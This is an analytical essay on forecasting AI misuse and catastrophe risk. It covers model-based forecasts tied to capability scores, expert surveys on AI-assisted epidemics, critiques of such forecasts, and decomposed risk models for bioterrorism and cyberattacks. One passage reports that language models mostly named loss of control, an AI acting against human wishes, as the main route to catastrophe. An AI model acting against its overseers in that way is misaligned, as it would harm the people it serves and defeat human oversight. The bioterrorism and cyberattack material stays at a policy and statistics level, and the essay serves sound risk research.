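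Each model estimates the highest ECI score that any AI will have six months later. On 10 September 2026, the median estimate for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts harms on the assumption that the score turns out higher or lower than its estimate. One assumed score is the model's own 75th percentile, which it estimates has a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, the forecast probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. From a baseline of 0.47%, that would be about 0.67%, though the Institute may have combined the four models' factors in a way that doesn't exactly match this multiplication.

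This multiplier is easier to interpret than the 2025 survey's because the condition comes from the model's own range of expected scores. If a model has a multiplier of 1.42 and its risk forecast never falls as the score rises, the top quarter of its expected scores must carry at least 1.42 times the baseline risk. That quarter then accounts for at least 0.25 × 1.42, or about 36%, of the baseline. The model's forecast does depend on the score, but most of the forecast risk could still come from cases where AI progress falls below that top quarter.

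The 1.42 is not an estimate of misuse risk. The ECI measures general ability, so a model could gain points for mathematics or programming without improving at virology. The forecast outcome is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population with AI as the proximate cause, whether a person misused the AI or it acted against human wishes. Language models' answers may mainly reflect the second possibility. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 241 models about existential risk from AI, 88% of the answers at default settings named loss of control as the main cause.

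AIRO also covers human-caused epidemics and cyber incidents, which are closer to misuse. For these, economic damage or illness can count in place of deaths, and $220 billion in damages counts as 100,000 deaths. An AIRO forecast of epidemics is therefore not directly comparable with the 2025 survey's 0.3%, which concerned only deaths.

LEAP put a similar question about AI-related catastrophe to people a few months earlier:

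| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models, baseline | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Median expert, baseline | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. A risk multiplier instead compares a scenario with the baseline, and by that measure rapid progress raises the median by a factor of 3.3 by 2030 and 2.5 by 2050. It makes sense that these factors are larger than AIRO's 1.42, because the rapid scenario has AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, while AIRO's condition is only a moderately high score six months ahead.

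### Why its makers trust the models, and how far

The Institute's practical argument is that models can answer far more questions than people, because they don't tire, and can take account of new events every week. A panel of models could work through the 32 combinations of safeguards in an afternoon. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that using language models for structured risk estimates cut the time from months to minutes. In one comparison, its panel of models came closer to a human panel than two human panels came to each other. This shows that the models can reproduce expert opinion, which is useful if the experts are right.

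The Forecasting Research Institute also cites the accuracy of AI forecasts. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on the Institute's own forecasting benchmark, and the AIRO launch post calls this "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Accuracy on ordinary questions also may not carry over to catastrophes. The Institute presents AIRO as a supplement to human forecasts and calls its forecasts under different policies preliminary.

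Its staff said, in conversations recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that about a year earlier models had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were working on a benchmark to measure this. Until they have results, there is less reason to trust the 1.42 than the 0.47%.

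Staff members are also studying whether models can distinguish conditional forecasts from causal ones. They use Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody can rerun the real world with a lower ECI score, so AIRO's multiplier, like the survey's, can be read as either conditional or causal.

The four models are also less independent than four separate experts. They come from only two companies, probably learned from much of the same text, and can find the same articles online. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a narrow range compared with the gap between worried experts and sceptics. They could agree because of similar training as easily as because of insight. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but OpenAI and Anthropic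 make the models used as forecasters here. Choosing models by their ECI scores may not help either, since *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that higher-scoring models made worse forecasts on some questions where extreme outcomes matter most.

A regulator who tied a rule to AIRO would also have to decide how much weekly change in its forecasts to ignore. The launch post gave a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and less than two weeks later Harford reported the figure as under 5%. The models' forecasts may have changed, or Harford may have misread the dashboard. If the rule had a legal threshold of 5.5%, this difference would have determined whether the rule applied.

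## The view that they mostly restate prior beliefs

Sceptics suspect that a conditional forecast mostly reflects what the forecaster already believed. They argue that a biologist will give a high or low estimate depending on whether he or she has long feared engineered viruses or finds such fears overblown, whatever test score the question mentions. If so, the median estimate depends mostly on who answered the survey, and a regulator learns little about AI from it.

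### What could justify the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their subject is forecasts of human extinction rather than misuse, but much of their reasoning applies to any unprecedented disaster. They think a forecaster can persuade a doubter only by pointing to similar past events, deducing the probability from a trusted theory, or offering a personal judgement.

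An estimate's reference class is the set of similar past cases it is based on. An insurer who picked a different set of drivers might get a risk estimate about 20% higher or lower. The choice matters more in politics, where Greece's possible exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving a treaty. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say neither is informative about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

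A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. The risk from AI depends on inventions and government decisions, for which there is no comparable theory.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters debate such risks for months. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mainly reflect what people believed when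 they took up the subject. They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows any skill at forecasting events this rare.

Epidemics are better suited to forecasting than extinction because forecasters can reason from natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and a few biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimates partly on such case studies. Past cases help more with the baseline forecast than with the conditional one, because the experts who answered the 2025 survey had no record of how often epidemics start in years when AI matches a team of virologists. The reference-class objection is therefore strongest against the conditional forecast, which the survey was designed to produce.

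One reader commented on the essay that if high estimates can't be defended, neither can low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people. They argue that a government has to explain its reasons to those its policies hurt, such as companies barred from releasing open models, and that an unexplained probability is not a reason. They favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Screening DNA orders might qualify, since it also guards against attackers who don't use AI, but a ban on open-weight models would not.

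### What testing against the past can show

The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem when it asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon".

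The usual remedy is to test a model on past events, but JASON gives several reasons to distrust the results. Researchers often build a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. If the test goes badly and they adjust the model, they have used the test data to build it, and a second test on the same data proves little. Researchers who make a hundred predictions can also publicise only the one that came true. Even a model that passes a fair test may fail on new cases, because terrorist groups differ and change their methods in response to defences.

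JASON shows the difficulty with a curve that other researchers had fitted to deaths in terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. Extending the curve gives about a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 within ten years, assuming that attacks are equally frequent every year and that all kinds of attack follow one pattern. If some kind of attack has never happened but would kill far more people than the others, the curve would understate the danger, and researchers could not tell this from the data. JASON's example is a terrorist nuclear bomb, and an AI-assisted epidemic would be another.

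Some people told JASON that models should be put to use quickly, without the normal scientific tests, because the threat was urgent. JASON called this advice misguided. Its report is therefore an early answer to the argument that forecasts are good enough to act on for now. JASON feared that officials would rely on premature models instead of collecting data. But it was advising on a long research programme, and it admitted that patient research might not meet immediate needs. If a company deciding on a release this month set aside the experts' estimate, it would have to rely on some other judgement that nobody has validated.

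JASON also accepted a more modest use for models, helping experts think through a problem. A conditional forecast could be defended on these grounds, since it gets specialists to spell out what would worry them. JASON wanted such models tested too, and asked whether they could produce surprising results or had the expected answer built in. The 2025 survey is open to the criticism that its answer was built in, because all thirteen of its conditions concerned what AI could do and none described a setback for AI.

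### How far people differ and how far a condition moves them

The two surveys of epidemic risk allow a rough check on the sceptics' claim. The middle half of the baselines that Parry and colleagues collected spanned a 200-fold range, while the 2025 survey's median rose only fivefold when respondents assumed that AI matched the virologists. The table applies that fivefold rise to three baselines from the later survey to show how much of the original disagreement would remain. The last column assumes that the epidemic kills 100,000 people.

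| | Baseline | After a fivefold rise | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | 0.025% | 20 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1,200 |
| Upper quartile | 1% | 5% | 4,000 |

Even after assuming that AI has matched the virologists, the low forecaster gives a risk only one-twelfth of the median forecaster's baseline. Knowing who the forecaster is helps more in predicting their estimate than knowing which condition they are assuming. In the later survey, imagining a trial with a fivefold gain in novices' success only about doubled the median estimate.

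The multiplier may still be informative. Suppose one forecaster's estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic is a hundred times another's. If the epidemic could come only from such people, the first forecaster's baseline will be about a hundred times as high. Yet both could agree that expert troubleshooting would let five times as many attempts succeed, and their knowledge of laboratories might justify that judgement.

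Medical researchers use the same fact to estimate how much smoking multiplies the risk of a rare disease without knowing how common the disease is. They compare the past habits of patients and healthy people. Their estimate comes from counting patients, though, whereas a forecaster's multiplier is a judgement.

This defence works only if people with very different baselines give similar multipliers. The summary of the 2025 survey reports group medians, which don't show whether they do. If individual multipliers varied as widely as the baselines, the sceptics would be right that both mostly restate prior beliefs. Even if the multipliers were all close to five, a government would still need a baseline to decide how much to spend, because the same multiplier in the table adds 20 expected deaths a year for one forecaster and 4,000 for another.

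Most forecasters in the later survey had expected a trial to find a significant benefit from language models, but it found none. Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned this result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the answers about imagined future trials also covered a much narrower range than before.

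The forecasts did change, but it is less clear that the trial result changed them. Parry and colleagues also showed people one another's forecasts, and some may have moved towards the group. Six of the 15 most accurate forecasters lowered their risk estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. If surprise at the result were driving the changes, one would expect a larger share of the less accurate forecasters to lower their estimates, because they had more to learn from it. The groups are small, though, and the counts don't show how far each person moved.

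### Unlike conditions, similar answers

In the 2025 survey, the experts' median was 1.5% for the virology test and 1.25% for the scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The two figures are close, but their order is puzzling. A test result that is only a sign of practical help should not be more worrying than the help itself, unless it also points to some other danger.

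A sceptic would say that the experts hardly used the details of the condition. On this view, they read that AI had become dangerous at biology, raised their baseline estimates by an amount that felt right, and would have given much the same number for any alarming condition. If so, the fivefold increase reflects general unease about AI, and a regulator could not use it to decide which benchmark to watch.

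The two medians are weak evidence for this. If all 46 experts answered, each median is the midpoint between the 23rd and 24th ranked answers. Middle answers of 1% and 1.5% would give 1.25%, and one expert changing their answer could close the gap between the medians. A different sample of experts could also easily have reversed their order. Because the same people answered both questions, the better test is to count how many rated the influenza scenario as riskier, which can't be worked out from the medians.

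Experts could also have had reasons to fear the test result more than the influenza scenario. That scenario concerns one virus, against which many people have some immunity, while an AI that can troubleshoot a wide range of virology experiments might help with worse viruses. It might also help trained scientists, whose accidents count towards the total. An expert who thought this way would have read both conditions carefully and still given similar probabilities under each.

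The later survey has better evidence on this point, because its conditions differed mainly in one number. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine future trials in which different shares of novices succeeded with the help of language models:

| Novices who succeed with language models | Median risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 points of risk across the whole range. Forecasters who ignored the condition would not produce such a steady rise. Ten times as many successful novices would bring only about four times the risk, which also makes sense because some outbreaks would start with trained scientists in either case.

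### The suggestion in the question

A steady rise in the forecasts may partly reflect how the question was asked. Anyone who sees figures of 5%, 25% and 50% can tell that the answers are supposed to go up, and can space them sensibly without any view about laboratories. A single condition also hints at the expected answer. If a group that studies biological risk asks how the danger would change once AI matched virologists, the group presumably thinks it would change, and experts who answer "not at all" may worry that they have missed the point. Psychologists call this a demand effect, in which people adjust their answers to what they think the questioner expects.

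Researchers could measure the effect with a placebo, by asking some experts to assume that AI had matched the best team of scholars at translating medieval poetry and seeing whether the epidemic forecast rose. A small rise might be reasonable, because the result would be a sign of general progress in AI, but a rise to 1.5% would suggest that any impressive condition is enough to raise the forecast that much.

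The trial with 5% success is close to a placebo, because it describes AI that gives novices little or no help. The median estimate there was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the first round. Merely asking people to imagine a result did not raise their estimates, which counts against the crudest version of the worry. A hint could still have inflated the answers to the more alarming conditions.

Researchers can also check a forecast by asking what the risk would be if the condition were *not* met. Suppose an expert puts the baseline risk at 0.3%, the risk if AI matches the virologists at 1.5%, and the risk if it doesn't at 0.3%, and thinks a match has a 10% chance. The weighted average of the two conditional forecasts is 0.42%, which contradicts the 0.3% baseline. The expert may have raised the first conditional forecast because they thought they were supposed to, without lowering the second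 to compensate. They may also have set the baseline too low. Either way, the researchers would know to ask again.

A question can also hint at a lower estimate, since asking about safeguards suggests that they help. Anyone who discounts the rise in the 2025 survey because the question hinted at it should also discount the fall in the median when the survey asked about safeguards.

### The Lugar survey

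An older survey shows how this kind of estimate can fare over twenty years. Richard Lugar, a US senator who worked to secure the weapons of the former Soviet Union, sent questions to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published these estimates of the chance of an attack somewhere in the world within ten years:

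| Type of attack | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 40% | 39.8% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of these attacks has happened since, and they call the experts' predictive ability poor. But ten years without an attack is weaker evidence against the experts than it looks. If the four risks were independent, the medians would imply about a one-in-three chance of no attack in that time, so the experts could have been right and the world moderately lucky. As an illustration, Booker and colleagues calculated that the absence of a nuclear attack should lower the average only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

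The same experts did worse on a question where luck mattered less. Lugar asked how many more countries would have nuclear weapons within 20 years. The median answer was six, and only three of the 63 respondents expected fewer than two. North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, is the only country to have acquired them since. At the end of 2009, in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), one respondent was already looking back at "our pessimistic findings".

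Warnings can prompt governments to act, and better security may have prevented some of what the experts feared. But people who make a career of studying a danger may also overrate it. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist made this point when the survey came out, adding that a greater risk makes the experts' knowledge more valuable.

The variation in the answers also fits the sceptics' view. Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 individual answers from the published charts and found that the type of attack and the length of time together explained 8% of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts, although nobody can confirm this without each expert's answers. Far more answers fell between 50% and 59% than in the ranges on either side, probably because many people chose exactly 50%, which often means "I don't know".

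The published ten-year median for a chemical attack, 15%, is probably a mistake. It equals the five-year median, which makes the forecasts look insensitive to the length of time. But by Booker and colleagues' count, only 35 of the 80 ten-year answers were below 20%, so the true median must have been at least 20%.

The 2025 survey avoided some of these weaknesses. It specified a minimum death toll for the epidemic, whereas Lugar asked only about "numerous fatalities", and it included superforecasters, whose answers were similar to the experts'. Lugar's survey asked no conditional questions, so it offers evidence only about baselines, not multipliers. It suggests that a panel of distinguished specialists can set its baseline too high, and that the error may take decades to show.

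Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it by mid-2023, and 105 of them used its results, either without criticism or despite some doubts. Lugar had written that the combined risk of an attack within five years was "as high as 50%", but Booker and colleagues could not derive that figure from the medians or averages. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which is otherwise careful about uncertainty, reports that the experts estimated the risk at 50%.

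## The view that the link should be broken into smaller steps

When an expert estimates a 1.5% risk of an epidemic once AI matches a team of virologists, that number combines their judgements about how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of those people could make a virus with AI's help, and how often a release would spread. Another expert who answers 0.1% may disagree about only one of these, but the two estimates don't show which.

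A decomposed risk model splits the path from AI capability to harm into steps and estimates each one separately. Its supporters hope that data can inform some of the steps, even though nobody has yet observed the whole path. For example, university records show how many people have studied biology, and a laboratory trial can measure how much AI helps novices. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add that publishing a number for every step lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Such a model can also help people choose safeguards, because it shows which steps stop most attackers today and whether AI would make those steps easier.

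### Righetti's six parameters

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 2025 survey, built a model for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, that breaks biological risk into smaller steps. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only epidemics that a lone actor starts on purpose and that kill more than 10,000 people. A lone actor here is one person, or a group of up to five, who takes no orders from a state or terrorist organisation.

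The survey's epidemic had to kill ten times as many people as the model's, but it could also begin with a laboratory accident or a state weapons programme. The two baselines measure different things, so the fact that they are close (0.15% for the model, 0.3% for the survey) doesn't confirm either. Righetti suggests reading the model's results as a lower bound on total biological risk from AI.

The model multiplies six parameters:

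expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| | What it measures | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | People with a given education and enough money to try | High |
| L | Share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low |
| O | Share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles, such as detection by police | Medium |
| R | Share who would try in a given year | Low |
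| E | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Low |
| D | Deaths if it does | High |

Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

The two parameters with a "high" rating are based on real data, but not on data about bioterrorism. For A, Righetti started with American statistics on degrees and wealth and scaled them up to the world. The estimate for D uses death tolls from natural pandemics, so it depends on the assumption that a deliberate epidemic would be about as severe.

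There is much less evidence for L. Righetti found one earlier numerical estimate, which gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people a 55–75% chance. Answers to the 2025 survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs, and Righetti settled on 1% and 20%. Some specialists Righetti interviewed thought even a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed.

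R is even harder to estimate, because someone has to decide which kinds of past violence resemble an attempt to start an epidemic. An estimate based on known attempts to acquire biological weapons is about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while one based on Americans' attempts to assassinate their president is about 0.1. The survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100, and Righetti thought some were so high that the forecasters may have misread the question. The model uses 0.03. This number draws on data, but choosing between the comparisons took judgement, much as choosing a reference class does in a forecast of the whole risk.

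For E, Righetti relied mainly on private conversations with experts. The survey's respondents had split into two camps on a closely related question, so Righetti gave their answers little weight.

### What changes when AI crosses a threshold

Righetti defines three capability thresholds by the results of studies with human participants or judges, not by benchmark scores:

- AI crosses the laboratory threshold if a randomised trial finds that it raises the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points.
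- It crosses the planning threshold if science graduates use it to write attack plans that a panel appointed by the US national security community scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.
- AI or another technology crosses the discovery threshold if a team of experts produces a virus design that most of such a panel expects to be comparable to COVID-19.

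This model can use the result of a laboratory trial directly, but to use a VCT score, someone would first have to judge what the score implies about a trial result. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from language models, which would be a reason to leave L near its baseline for the models it tested.

In the main scenario, AI crosses the laboratory and planning thresholds and nobody adds new safeguards. An arrow in the table marks each value that Righetti changes.

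| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The chance that a release becomes an epidemic (E) stays at 20%, and the death toll (D) at 2.5 million. Righetti's summary tables label O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculations use it as the share who succeed.

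With these changes, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attack. Multiplying the values in the table shows that biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk but only a fifth of the risk in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for about 60%.

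Righetti keeps O the same even after AI crosses the planning threshold, assuming that AI's help with planning is roughly cancelled out by a change in who gets through the laboratory stage. Righetti reasons that the few novices who can make a virus today must be unusually able or determined, so they would also be good at everything else. With AI's help, more ordinary people would get through the laboratory stage, and they would handle the later obstacles less well.

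The trial that defines the laboratory threshold would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in science graduates' success from 1% to 11%. That change alone raises the product of the table's values from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the PhDs and the other non-specialists, which brings the risk to 0.69%. Finally, Righetti doubles R for the two less expert groups, reasoning that more people would try if they thought they could succeed, and this brings the risk to 1.14%. When the changes are applied in this order, about a third of the increase follows from the trial and the rest from Righetti's judgement about what else would change.

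However, the order matters because the parameters are multiplied together. If R had doubled first, with everything else at its baseline, the risk would have risen by only 0.04 percentage points. Righetti's interviewees made a similar point by comparing the defences against bioterrorism to slices of Swiss cheese. Removing one slice does little harm while the others hold, but removing several does much more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

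When AI also crosses the discovery threshold, Righetti raises E to 30% and D to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths jump to 52,000.

### Why the medians do not multiply exactly

Righetti gives each parameter a range as well as a best guess. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figures are the medians of the results.

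Multiplying the published values by hand gives slightly different answers from the model's, partly because the sum of several medians generally differs from the median of the total. The model's median chance that someone attempts an attack in a given year is 0.35% for biology PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups together is 1%.

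A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose each of three groups independently has a 60% chance of contributing 1 unit of risk and a 40% chance of contributing 100. The median for each group is 1, and the three medians add up to 3. But the chance that at least one group contributes 100 is 78%, so the median total is 102. Even when each group will probably contribute little, it can be quite likely that at least one of them contributes a lot.

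Some of the published values also seem to be means. The baseline risk of 0.15% times 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, well above the published median of 2,000. Righetti's range for D is 100,000 to 10 million. If the uncertainty is lognormal (bell-shaped on a scale where each step multiplies the number by ten), the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. Using 1 million instead of 2.5 million gives 1,500 deaths, closer to the published median.

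A government that wants to minimise deaths on average should use the simulation's mean, because it takes into account the rare results with enormous death tolls. The baseline interval for expected deaths runs from 146 to 35,000 a year. If the results are roughly lognormal, their mean is about 9,000 a year, more than four times Righetti's headline median.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has applied the same idea to cyberattacks, starting with a pilot study of one step, developing and deploying malware. Murray and colleagues estimated that a criminal group attacking a large company would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without a language model, if it had already tricked an employee into giving it access.

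To estimate the chance with a model, the experts used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles, with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts had to suppose it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve.

SaferAI invited twenty people who knew about both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway through. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues report excluding two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The remaining five thought that the models of early 2025 would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

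The experts worked in two groups. They made a private estimate for each puzzle, read and discussed the others' estimates within their own group, and then estimated again. The final answers for four of the puzzles show how far the groups moved apart:

| First solve time of the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
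| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Only five people answered for the two harder puzzles in this table, three in Group A and two in Group B.

Group A thought that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that a puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, whereas a real attack involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. Using this method showed that the groups disagreed about how well the puzzles represent real attacks. Averaging their forecasts for the 244-minute puzzle would have given around 48%, a figure that matched nobody's opinion.

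The discussions probably widened the gap between the groups. Before the groups discussed the 244-minute puzzle, the lowest estimate in Group A was 40% and the highest in Group B was 35%. Afterwards, they were 55% and 33%. Each expert heard only their own group's arguments, so dividing the same experts differently might have produced a different split.

The pilot had other problems. The experts had fifteen minutes for each puzzle, and some said they felt drawn to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Experts also asked how well the company was defended, how much time the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or only once. Without clear answers, they made different assumptions. Some suspected that a few puzzles had long solve times because they were tedious, which would make solving them less impressive. Murray and colleagues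 concluded that more hacking puzzles would not resolve the dispute, and recommended trials that measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

### SaferAI's full method

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) set out a method for modelling the whole path to harm. They begin with a specific scenario, defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. They then estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. A baseline without AI comes from crime statistics and past cases, reviewed by a specialist.

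Next, the researchers pair each parameter with one indicator of AI ability, usually a benchmark. They pick about five of its tasks, from easy to hard, to represent five levels of capability. For each level, experts assume that a model can solve that level's task, and all easier ones, more than nine times out of ten. This definition removes one of the ambiguities in the pilot.

For every parameter at every level, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss their estimates and then revise them. The researchers spread the work out to avoid tiring the experts, and one scenario may take an expert a month of part-time work.

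A simulation then combines the answers, taking all the values for each run from one randomly chosen expert. It does this because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step will probably expect the same for the other steps. If the simulation mixed different experts' answers, high and low estimates would tend to cancel out, and the result would look more certain than it is.

If an attack requires every step to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances for the steps, so small changes at every step can have a large effect on the total. An attack with ten required steps, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 85%, the attack succeeds about 20% of the time. Similarly, an expert who is slightly too pessimistic about every step can be far too pessimistic about the total.

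Murray and colleagues don't claim that more steps are always better. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark, but researchers must then list the ways an attack could happen, and attackers may find others. An expert who estimates the chance that a government's hackers get into a network can allow for unknown methods, while a model that adds up listed methods leaves them out. Experts may also imagine different attacks when answering about separate steps, so that the combined result describes no attack that could happen.

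The method has other gaps that make its totals uncertain. It assigns one benchmark to a parameter even when the real task requires several abilities. It also doesn't formally link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although better odds would presumably attract more people. In Righetti's model, that effect made up almost half of the increase. Murray and colleagues also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and probably understate the risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage.

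### Results for cyber misuse

SaferAI applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. As indicators of AI ability, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine human experts estimated the parameters of one scenario. For the other eight, language models playing experts with different professional backgrounds made the estimates, and one human specialist checked these for implausible values.

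In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. A system that could solve every task in the benchmarks would raise it much further. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the other way round. All four factors contributed to the increase across the scenarios, so a defender who watched only for a higher success rate might miss a rise in the number of attacks.

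The researchers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the increase in seven out of nine is not a finding about cyberattacks in general. It may be more surprising that two of the scenarios showed no increase. The figures also describe 2025 models. Claude 4.5 solved about 60% of Cybench at the time, up from roughly 20% for Claude 3.7 earlier that year.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. A survey limited to an attack's chance of success would therefore understate the experts' disagreement about the risk. The disagreement also grew as the experts considered harder benchmark tasks.

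The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but often expected AI to increase the quantities by less. Their estimates of total risk were lower, their ranges were narrower, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the task. Like Group B in the pilot, they were sceptical about models that solve all of Cybench because the benchmark contains only hacking puzzles. SaferAI used simulated experts for eight scenarios, so it may have built one side's answer to an open dispute into most of its results.

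For some steps, such as deceiving an employee, the researchers had no suitable benchmark. They asked for estimates based on Cybench or BountyBench anyway, and assumed that a model that did well on those benchmarks would also have some ability at these steps. For now, they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Some of the predictions can be checked, which is an advantage over a single forecast of catastrophe. In one scenario, criminal groups each carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If no increase appeared, the researchers would know which estimate to reconsider. However, criminals and defenders will both be using new models by then, so it will be hard to attribute any change to one level of AI ability.

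### Whether the prior has only moved

A sceptic can object that the product of six guesses is still a guess, since someone who already fears bioterrorism can choose a high value for R or E. Righetti concedes that researchers with similar models have reached very different conclusions about risks such as nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

The review of Righetti's model seems to count against the objection. Six experts and five superforecasters gave their own estimates for the parameters and the totals. Their median risk was 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% once AI had crossed the laboratory and planning thresholds, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. If each person had simply entered their prior beliefs, one might expect larger differences. (GovAI's web summary gives the lower pair of figures as Righetti's own conclusion, but the full report attributes them to the reviewers.)

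But the reviewers were assessing a report that contained Righetti's evidence and reasoning, so they may have started from its numbers and adjusted them a little. A stricter test would give the same evidence to people who had not seen any estimates.

The model is not fully independent of the 2025 survey either, because Righetti used the survey's answers as evidence for several parameters, including L, O and R. If respondents shared a mistaken belief about how many people want to start an epidemic, that belief could have affected both their forecasts and the model.

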